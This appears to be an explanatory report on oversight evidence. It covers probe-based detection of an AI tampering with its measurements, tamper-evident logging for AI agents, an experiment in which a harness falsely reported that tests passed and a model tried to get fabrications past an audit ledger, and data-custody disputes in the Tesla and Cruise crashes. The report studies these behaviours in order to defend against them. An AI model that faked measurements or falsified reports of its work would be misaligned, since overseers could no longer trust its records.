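**Probing after concept erasure** removes information that real and fake positives share. The researchers average the embeddings of untrusted examples with all good measurements, then subtract the average for those with at least one bad measurement. The result is a direction, *d*, that represents "all the measurements look good". They remove this direction from each embedding:

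*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*, with *d* scaled to length 1

They then remove the direction for good measurements from the activations and train a probe on the trusted set. Since the probe can no longer rely on that direction, it may learn one for the outcome instead.

**Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the whole model to predict each individual measurement on every example, but it leaves untrusted positives out of the training for the combined question, "Are all the measurements good?" This way, the model isn't trained to answer "yes" to the combined question on examples where tampering succeeded. Ideally, it will base that answer on whether the diamond is there.

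### What the detectors achieved

Roger and colleagues evaluated each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a better score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best method, but far from perfect | Clearly above the baselines, but well below the ground truth probe | Below the baselines |
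| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Above the baselines | Above the baselines | Below the baselines |
| Probing after concept erasure | Above the baselines | Above the baselines | No reported gain | Below the baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor | No reported gain | Below the baselines |

The paper describes the diamond results inconsistently. It says in one passage that all the methods fall well short of the ground truth probe, but in another that four of them come close to it.

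An AUROC of 0.93 still leaves many errors. Suppose the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, and developers set a threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes. Of the 2,000 fake positives in the diamond training data, 100 would pass. The same threshold would reject about a third of the 8,000 real positives, or roughly 2,600. Developers may accept that loss when filtering training data, but an auditor could not treat each rejected example as proven tampering.

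The diamond test was also easier than the full problem because the researchers excluded from scoring any case where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. These cases made up half of the generated data.

On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. Every advanced method failed on the function dataset. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether this failure was realistic or resulted from how they had built the dataset, in which failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

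### Whether the detectors' premises hold

These methods depend on the model representing the difference between a safe diamond and a convincing fake, but a model might predict measurements without representing it. Roger and colleagues suggest that in the function dataset, the model may predict each test's result from only the lines of code that the test runs, without computing whether the whole function is correct. When they replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters in the diamond programs, the model's predictions became only slightly less accurate. The model apparently relied on patterns that had little to do with what it had learned about Python, which makes it less certain that it was tracking the diamond through each program.

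Researchers can check this premise by training a probe on the true outcomes, where those are known. This ground truth probe was almost perfect on the stories, so the information was present in the model even though the detectors only partly recovered it. The probe did badly on function correctness, so there may have been little to recover. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from earlier work that language models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it in their answers. That supports the premise in general, but it can't establish what a particular model represents about a particular diamond.

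Even if the model contains the information, researchers have to be able to read it, and the model may not represent the world as people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what occupies each point in space but has no single value for where the diamond is. A reporter could search those points for the diamond, but more abstract concepts may be much harder to translate. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the developers and the model use the same variables.

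Probes have had some success at reading such information. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that most studies agree language models probably represent truthfulness linearly, a form that a simple probe can detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the tampering benchmark. On role-playing responses, the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary control responses. However, the researchers already knew which responses were deceptive, and an overseer facing the diamond problem does not.

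A probe may also detect something closely related to its intended target instead of the target itself. When Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, their best method failed. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, which doesn't help when tampering succeeds completely. Training the whole model on the same task worked much better, and some versions reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

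The remaining assumption is that a detector trained on cases people understand will also work on cases they don't. The main objection is Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which is perfect on the first kind of case and useless on the second. Roger and colleagues reply that tampering has a structure that other hidden facts may lack. A clumsy attempt at tampering, such as hacking only one of two cameras, produces conflicting footage that a detector can learn from. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond is clumsy, it usually fails, and all the measurements show the failure.

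Roger and colleagues acknowledge that this reply has limits. Some kinds of tampering might never leave evidence, even when they fail. An outsider might attack a camera while the AI successfully protects the diamond, and the detector could mistake that for tampering by the AI. Training that penalises inconsistent measurements may also leave few examples of half-successful tampering to learn from. People could write some examples, or train a separate copy of the model to produce them in a safer setting.

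In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on models that researchers had trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The detectors flagged any case where a model's internal features differed substantially from those in a training environment, whether or not it involved tampering. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the approach may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

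*Probing the Geometry of Truth* is more encouraging. It found that probes could generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes changing the training instead. During training, developers would tell the model how good the oversight of each answer was, with examples ranging from poor to good. In use, they would ask it to answer as though an ideal evaluator were checking. The model might learn how answers should change as oversight improves. But no person can act as an ideal evaluator on the hardest cases, so developers would still rely on the model to extend the pattern to cases they could not check.

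## Tamper-evident logs and what they leave unproved

Even when a measurement is true, somebody can change the stored entry later. A log is *tamper-evident* if a check would reveal such a change. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) aim to detect tampering rather than prevent it, because they consider it impractical to stop dishonest log keepers from altering or destroying records in their own custody. Detection works only if somebody examines the log.

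Suppose the controller in the valve example writes one entry a minute from 14:00 to 14:07. The sixth entry, at 14:05, correctly records that the valve failed to close. Someone at the company later wants to change it to record that the valve closed.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

The controller can store a hash beside each log entry. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a hash, so changing an entry but not its hash will leave a detectable mismatch. This check won't catch an editor who also replaces the hash, or one who deletes the entry and its hash together.

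A *hash chain* ties each entry to the one before it by including the previous hash in the calculation:

*hᵢ* = H(*entryᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*)

The symbol ‖ means joining two items end to end. Changing the sixth entry changes *h₆*, which then no longer fits *h₇*. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain. But the editor can recalculate *h₆*, *h₇* and *h₈* to make a new valid chain. The editor can also delete the last three entries, which is called *truncation*, and the remaining five will still fit together.

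The controller can digitally sign each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An editor without the secret key can't sign recalculated hashes, but can still truncate the log, because the signature on *h₅* remains valid after the later entries are deleted.

A signature also doesn't stop whoever holds the key, in this example the company, from rewriting the log. A thief who copies the key can rewrite last month's entries as easily as today's. In Zhao's email case, the firm signs and chains the agent's log, but Zhao notes that nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could rewrite the log and sign it again.

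A *trusted timestamp* makes backdating harder. An outside service receives a hash of the log and signs it together with the current time, so someone who rewrites the March log in June can't get a March timestamp for the new version. But it doesn't stop someone from preparing two versions in March and getting both timestamped.

### Protecting entries written before a break-in

In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined *forward integrity*, which protects old entries even if an intruder takes every key on the machine. In a simple version, the machine and a trusted party elsewhere both start with a secret key, *K₁*. The machine seals each entry with a *message authentication code*, a kind of hash that nobody can calculate without the key. It then calculates the next key and erases the old one:

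*Kᵢ₊₁* = H(*Kᵢ*)

An intruder who takes over just after 14:05 finds only *K₇*. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover *K₆*, so the intruder can't reseal an altered sixth entry. The trusted party can still check that entry, because it can calculate every later key from *K₁*.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect logs on untrusted machines with little computation. An attacker who captures the machine can't read entries made before the capture, and can't alter or destroy them without detection.

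Truncation becomes riskier for the intruder in the simple version. An intruder who deletes everything after 14:02 lacks the key for the next entry, so they can't continue the log from there. The log stops as if the machine had lost power, and the trusted party has to notice that it should have continued. Entries after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder can seal false ones with the current key.

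Forward integrity suits a company that fears hackers, but not an auditor who suspects the company. Crosby and Wallach explain that it assumes the machine keeping the log can be trusted until some moment of failure. The valve company controls its machine from the start, so it could copy *K₁* before the machine erases it, then reseal any entry later. Crosby and Wallach instead treat the log keeper as untrusted throughout and have auditors regularly demand proofs.

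### Proving an entry with three hashes

Those proofs use a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. In the valve log, *h₁* to *h₈* are now the hashes of the eight separate entries. The log keeper combines them as follows:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | *h₁*, *h₂*, *h₃*, *h₄*, *h₅*, *h₆*, *h₇*, *h₈* |
| Pairs | *h₁₂*, *h₃₄*, *h₅₆*, *h₇₈* |
| Fours | *h₁₋₄*, *h₅₋₈* |
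| Root | H(*h₁₋₄* ‖ *h₅₋₈*) |

Suppose an auditor already has the root, and the company produces the sixth entry. To prove that this entry is in the log, the company supplies three hashes: *h₅*, *h₇₈* and *h₁₋₄*. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Calculate *h₆* from the entry.
2. Combine *h₅* and *h₆* to get *h₅₆*.
3. Combine *h₅₆* and *h₇₈* to get *h₅₋₈*.
4. Combine *h₁₋₄* and *h₅₋₈* to get the root.

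If the result matches the auditor's root, the log contained exactly this entry in sixth place, because altering the entry would change *h₆* and therefore the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which helps if they are confidential.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million. Crosby and Wallach compared the two structures for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

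A Merkle tree reduces the work of each check, so auditors can check far more often and may catch changes to entries that nobody would otherwise have re-examined. Checking an entire signed chain against the same outside record would expose any alteration that the tree exposes. The company can still build a new tree from altered entries, and every proof from that tree will match its new root, so the auditor needs a root from before the alteration to detect the change.

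### Checkpoints held by somebody else

A *checkpoint* of such a log typically contains the root, the number of entries and the log keeper's signature. Suppose the company sends an inspector a checkpoint at 14:05, when the log has six entries. A common way to build the unfinished tree is to join *h₅₆* directly to *h₁₋₄*, so the root is H(*h₁₋₄* ‖ *h₅₆*). At 14:07 the company sends another checkpoint, for eight entries.

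The inspector can now ask for a *consistency proof*, which shows that the later log still contains everything in the earlier one. The company supplies *h₁₋₄*, *h₅₆* and *h₇₈*. The inspector combines *h₁₋₄* with *h₅₆* and compares the result with the 14:05 root. The inspector then combines *h₅₆* with *h₇₈*, combines *h₁₋₄* with that hash, and compares the result with the 14:07 root. If both match, the first six entries haven't changed.

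If the company altered the sixth entry between the two checkpoints, the old root would require the original *h₅₆* and the new root a different one, so no single set of hashes could pass both comparisons. This holds even if the company has the signing key, so an outside checkpoint also limits the damage from a stolen key. The checkpoint also exposes truncation, because a log with five entries can't match a checkpoint for six.

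The company can still rewrite or delete anything it has added since the last checkpoint. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) estimate the cost of more frequent checkpoints. Their prototype records an AI agent's actions and publishes checkpoints on a public *blockchain*, a shared database that no single organisation controls. If an agent takes one action a second, a checkpoint every 100 actions leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed and would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheaper network linked to Ethereum. A checkpoint every ten actions would reduce the exposure to ten seconds and cost about $23. These figures combine measured usage on a test network with assumed prices.

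An operator can also delay publishing a checkpoint while deciding what the log should contain, so someone has to monitor whether checkpoints arrive on schedule.

### Different versions for different readers

The valve company could keep two logs, an accurate one recording that the valve failed to close and a false one recording that it closed. It could send the accurate log's checkpoints to its insurer and the false log's checkpoints to the safety regulator. Each reader would receive valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. This is called a *split view* or *fork*, and neither reader can detect it alone.

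The insurer and the regulator would discover the fork if they compared checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach propose that clients and auditors pass checkpoints to one another, or that the log keeper publish them where everyone gets the same copy. Another defence is *witness cosigning*, in which several independent parties sign each checkpoint before readers accept it. It fails if the witnesses collude with the log keeper or never compare what they sign.

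Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their prototype against four kinds of tampering, each at ten places in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The table shows how many attempts each version of the log exposed.

| Tampering | Plain log | With a hash chain | With a Merkle tree added | With outside checkpoints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
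| Deleting an entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. Only outside checkpoints exposed the forks. The study is a preprint in which the developers tested their own system, and the simulated attacker was weak. A competent attacker with access to the whole log would have recalculated the later hashes, and the chain alone would not have revealed the changes. The high scores for the chain and the local Merkle tree don't apply to a company that can rebuild both.

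Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth the cost mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to hold the checkpoints. Otherwise, a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler, although they did not test these alternatives. The parties must still know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or the operator could publish a second history from another account. They also need a copy of the entries, because the checkpoint proves that a log existed but can't restore its contents.

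### What trusted hardware adds

Checkpoints expose later changes to a log, but they don't identify the program that wrote it. Trusted hardware can supply evidence of which program did. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor, designed so that other software on the machine can't read or alter what runs inside it. In *remote attestation*, the processor calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An auditor can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a published, inspected version.

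Suppose the valve company has to run an approved logging program inside such an environment. If it installs a modified version that omits failed closures, the hash will differ and the auditor will know. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest applying this to the gateway through which an agent uses its tools. Auditors would then have evidence that the gateway was running the approved code, instead of relying on the operator's assurance that it had left the recorder on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work, so their tests don't show how well it would perform.

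The approved program may leave things out of the log. The normal release of SWE-agent, the software-repair harness, fails to save some rejected replies. Attestation would correctly identify the release as unmodified, but those replies would still be missing. An agent can also act without leaving an entry if it can reach the internet without using the gateway.

Attestation also doesn't show that the program's input was true. If a technician raises the flow meter's low-flow cut-off, the meter will report zero while liquid is still passing the valve, and an approved program on genuine hardware will record zero. The meter could have its own protected processor and sign each reading, so that nobody could alter it on its way to the log. But the meter would still sign a wrong reading if its sensor were jammed or if somebody were disturbing the sensor with sound or laser light.

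Crosby and Wallach point out that systems relying on this hardware also depend on protecting it from an attacker with complete physical access, which a company being audited normally has. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that even an attested gateway could leave the record incomplete if somebody compromised the attestation key or if an action took a route outside the attested boundary.

### When the log is false from the start

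The methods above protect an entry only after it has been written. In Crosby and Wallach's design, separate clients submit events to an untrusted log keeper, and each client can demand proof that the log contains its event. Crosby and Wallach assume that clients behave correctly when they submit events. An AI agent's harness often both produces the events and keeps the log, so no separate client would notice if the harness omitted an event.

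Dai and colleagues tested this case in the preprint *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that lets a language model edit code, then altered aider to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model supposedly reported that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain was still valid in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

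A second log, kept outside aider, exposed all 28 falsehoods. Dai and colleagues call it a *ledger* and record it at two points that a harness can't avoid:

- **Between the harness and the model.** A relay copies each request to the language model and each reply.
- **On the computer where the agent works.** A monitor records the programs that start, the files that change, and each program's *exit code*, a number that indicates whether it succeeded.

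Software then compares the log with the ledger in one direction to find omissions and in the other to find fabrications and rewrites. Financial auditors use similar tests for completeness and occurrence.

Language models did not reliably detect omissions by reading the logs. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each log was a faithful account. One judged 7 of the 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. The other judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest logs. They flagged the fabricated paragraph more often, in 14 and 11 of the 14 logs respectively.

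The 28 runs were an easy test for the ledger because the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder test, they set the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a model from a different company. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered logs. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, in each case because SWE-agent had dropped part of the record.

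False alarms depended heavily on how well the rules fitted the log format. In another test, the ledger exposed 109 of 115 altered logs, but the original rules also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered ones. Further exemptions, some of which the researchers wrote after reading these logs, reduced the false alarms to 1. An auditor working with a new format would probably start with a false-alarm rate closer to 37 in 115.

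The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. In the first of two rounds, 35 of its 50 attempts succeeded, all by repeating a genuine sentence from the log. The researchers then changed one line of the software so that each sentence in the ledger could match only one in the log, and all 50 attempts in the second round failed.

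### What the outside ledger can miss

The ledger's record of the model's messages can't reveal a false result if the harness gives the model the same false result. Dai and colleagues made a harness change the output of a failing test to a pass before the model or the log received it. The false result then entered the ledger as part of a genuine message to the model. But the monitor on the computer had recorded the test program's exit code, which still indicated failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that contained a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

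The relay doesn't copy the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model. A harness could change a figure in it without changing the exit code, which contains much less information than the output. The experiments also covered only five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent that runs for days.

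The ledger has its own hash chain and outside timestamps, which are useful because the harness didn't write the record they protect. Auditors must still trust the ledger's operator, who can delete the whole database or leave out entries as they arrive. In the runs with the third company's model, Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with that company's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. An auditor could use such copies to check the operator, but only for messages to and from the model, and only if the company has kept them.

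### Valid seals on incomplete records

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a preprint, describes a more elaborate recorder that combines signatures, trusted timestamps, a Merkle tree and witness cosigning. In the developer's own tests, agents worked through ten scenarios about whether to release a piece of software, and the checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested.

The same tests measured whether the records were complete. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through one widely used protocol. But the scenarios also involved other kinds of evidence, and the average completeness score was 0.652 out of 1 when measured against everything expected in each scenario. The signatures and Merkle tree protect only what entered the record, so they would be equally valid whether or not the record was complete.

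The score fell short because NovaFabric does not yet capture some kinds of event. An earlier version had also lost three streams of events through ordinary programming errors. The part of the program that ran the agent had never received the recorder, and another part silently discarded a network event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found these errors, which checking the seals would not have revealed, by comparing the records with a list of what each scenario should have produced, and fixed them before the runs that scored 0.652.

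NovaFabric is also designed to drop or summarise events when its temporary storage fills up, so that the agent can keep working. An operator could instead make the agent wait until the recorder has stored each event. Fewer events would go missing, but a fault in the recorder could then stop the agent. Stopping may be safer than acting without a record if the agent moves money, but it may not be if the agent controls a cooling pump.

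The seals depend on the honesty of whoever holds the signing key, who can sign a false record that passes every later check. NovaFabric can require one key to propose an action and a different key to approve it, but one person may hold both. NovaFabric can also attest that it removed passwords and other secrets from a record before sharing it, but this covers only the secrets its scanner found.

Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder never receives an action that bypasses the gateway. It gives each log entry separate fields for the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what the agent ran and what changed as a result. In a test on synthetic incidents, a search of a plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry, though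 part of that improvement came from a better search tool. Still, a field for human approval makes it easier to see when no approval is on record.

The protection adds little computing time. The full version took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. An operator can't easily justify leaving out tamper evidence because of this overhead, although managing keys and outside checkpoints also takes work.

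### What EU law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that, under the amended timetable, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

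As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, the Article does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. The quoted wording does not require an outside checkpoint or a second writer, and it does not rule out a log that the operator can edit. A company could therefore have automatic logging and still be unable to prove to an outsider that nobody had changed the entries.

Technical standards could fill in some of this detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging for AI systems. Its European counterpart, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao's 2026 paper, standards bodies are still drafting their guidance on logging. The documents Zhao read set out what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

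The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent authorisation goes further than Article 12 by requiring audit records to be tamper-evident. It also lists seven fields that each record must contain. Zhao points out that these include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A firm could record all seven fields, pass every integrity check, and still have no record of where its agent sent a contract.

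## Who keeps the record and who can extract it

An unaltered record helps an outsider only if they can obtain and read it. That depends on *custody*, which means who holds the record, who has handled it, and who can read or delete it. Suppose an inspector asks the valve company for the controller's data from 14:05 and gets nothing useful. At least four failures could explain this.

| What went wrong | In the valve example | Where the information might still be |
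|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | The controller logs commands but not the valve's position | Another instrument, such as a neighbour's meter |
| Somebody or something deleted it | The controller overwrote its memory after thirty days | A second copy, or traces left on the storage chip |
| Outsiders can't read it | The file is in a format that only the manufacturer's software opens | The same file, if the manufacturer helps or somebody works out the format |
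| The company disclosed only part of it | The company sends the flow readings but leaves out the pump's | The company's own files |

The company's reply may not reveal which failure occurred, because a company that answers "we have no such data" may have searched in the wrong place.

### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022,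 and the court combined the cases as *Benavides v. Tesla*.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally compiles what the company calls a *snapshot*. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes it as a package of data from which Tesla can make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding just before the impact. The car compresses the package and sends it to Tesla over the mobile network.

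In this case the upload worked. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion, as was standard practice. On most computers, unlinking a file removes its name from the index and frees the space for reuse, but the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. Only Tesla could search the servers that held the uploaded copy, and what remained of the car's own copy was in the wreck.

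The Florida Highway Patrol took the car's computers. Its investigator, David Riso, contacted Tesla's deputy general counsel in May 2019, and the company arranged for him to bring the parts to a service centre. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician there normally handled damaged batteries and had no training in forensic data recovery. The technician connected equipment from the wreck to another Tesla, then told Riso that the data were corrupted. Tesla later sent Riso some data from the dashboard computer and a video from one forward-facing camera, but no snapshot, and he closed his investigation without it.

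The technician later signed a sworn declaration that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. The technician said in court that he hadn't read the declaration carefully enough.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla told the court that it normally indexes each snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car never sent the snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had no log data beyond what it had already produced. The failed search could equally have meant that the index was incomplete, and only Tesla could check.

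In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them after five years. Both sides inspected them together on 30 October. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot and found evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla acknowledged that it had held the data since before the lawsuit.

What happened on Tesla's servers is still unclear. David Shoemaker, a manager on the Autopilot team, testified that the most plausible explanation for the missing data was that somebody at Tesla had deleted it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone had singled out this snapshot, and suggested it was "caught up" in the deletion of a large batch of files. But the court concluded in its order that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. Both could be true if a deletion removed the usual index entries but left the data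 elsewhere, although the order does not establish this.

### Why the copy should come before the power

The recovery depended on a *forensic copy*, which duplicates everything on a storage chip, including space the device treats as empty. An ordinary download copies only the files the device still lists, so it would have missed a snapshot the car had removed from that list.

Switching on the computer first would have put the snapshot at risk. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. Any of these may write to the chip, and the space holding the unlinked snapshot was free for reuse. An overwrite is permanent, but an examiner who makes a mistake with a copy can start again from another.

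According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to find out what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking these computers apart and was advising the plaintiffs, objected strongly. The parties eventually agreed on terms for him to extract the data himself. Kushner reports that he worked at the chip level and bypassed Tesla's software, while a former Secret Service specialist checked each step against forensic protocol. The specialist made four copies so each party could have one. Greentheonly then opened a copy on his laptop in a Starbucks and found the snapshot within minutes.

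Giving every party a copy also protects against later disputes, because if the parties hash the copy at the outset, none can alter its version afterwards without producing a mismatch. The copy cannot restore anything that the power-up in 2019 had already overwritten, so custody has to begin soon after the event. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews the software in self-driving cars, advising Tesla owners to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. Koopman had no direct knowledge of the Key Largo case. In the same article, the lawyer Mike Nelson recalls insurers who sold wrecked cars for salvage, after which the parts were "strewn all over North America".

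Outsiders may not be able to repeat this recovery on newer cars. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Such controls can protect an owner's private information from thieves, but they also mean that a plaintiff who has the computer may still need the manufacturer's help to read the data.

### What the recovered data could show

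The augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 miles an hour, or 91 feet a second, the car would have been about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact at those distances. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the car was planning a path through the parked truck.

By the time of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), neither side disputed that the car had also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. The car did not sound a warning about the obstacles or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert that gave no cause.

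These details show much of what the software perceived and commanded, which nobody could have learned from the single camera video Tesla gave the police. But they don't explain why the car failed to brake. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and the parties disagreed about whether this had disabled automatic emergency braking. A recording that shows the pedal pressed and the brakes off fits either view. To choose between them, an investigator would need the design documents, the code, or a test on a similar car. Tesla's representative testified that in 2019 the emergency braking was not designed to operate in this kind of T-junction collision. Moore never conclusively testified that it should have triggered.

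The snapshot also couldn't show what would have happened if the car had braked. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 miles an hour. Braking at the 170-foot detection might therefore have only just prevented the crash. The plaintiffs claimed that other log data showed the radar detecting the truck from more than 350 feet, which would have left much more room. The extra room matters only if the software should have treated the radar signal as an obstacle in the car's path.

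Evidence about McGee came mostly from other sources. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down and had dropped his phone, and he later testified about what he expected Autopilot to do. Tesla had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. None of this could establish whether an earlier warning would have made him look up in time.

The car's own computer wrote the snapshot, so recovering it independently did not make it an independent record. The forensic copy was good evidence that Tesla's staff had not edited the file after the crash. But if the software had missed an object, the list of detections would have left it out too, and investigators would have had to find it in the camera footage.

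### The sanctions, the verdict and the appeal

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never think about hiding the data, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought there was too much going on for the failure to be unintentional.

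The plaintiffs had asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter a default judgment, which would have decided the case against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. To impose such a severe penalty, she had to find that Tesla had acted wilfully or in bad faith, that this had prejudiced the plaintiffs, and that no milder penalty would be adequate. In April 2025 she found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy the data, and attributed the delay to a "negligent failure" to find and produce evidence the company already had. The plaintiffs now had the data and three months to prepare for trial, so she ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and analysing it.

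On 1 August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the damage. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was about the car's safety, so it does not overturn the judge's finding that the failure to produce the data was negligent.

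The data dispute may still have influenced the jury. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs had spent much of the trial alleging a cover-up. The judge had ruled that the handling of data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla objected that its conduct after the crash could not make it more likely that the car was defective. The plaintiffs' expert, Missy Cummings, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

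The judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs defended the verdict there in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), and Tesla was still asking the court to vacate it that November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The company maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.

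### When the company has the recording but omits part of the event

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise easily found its data on the crash, including video that showed the dragging.

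Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it had told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. In its written report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise disclosed that the car had hit a pedestrian but left out that it had then moved again with her trapped.

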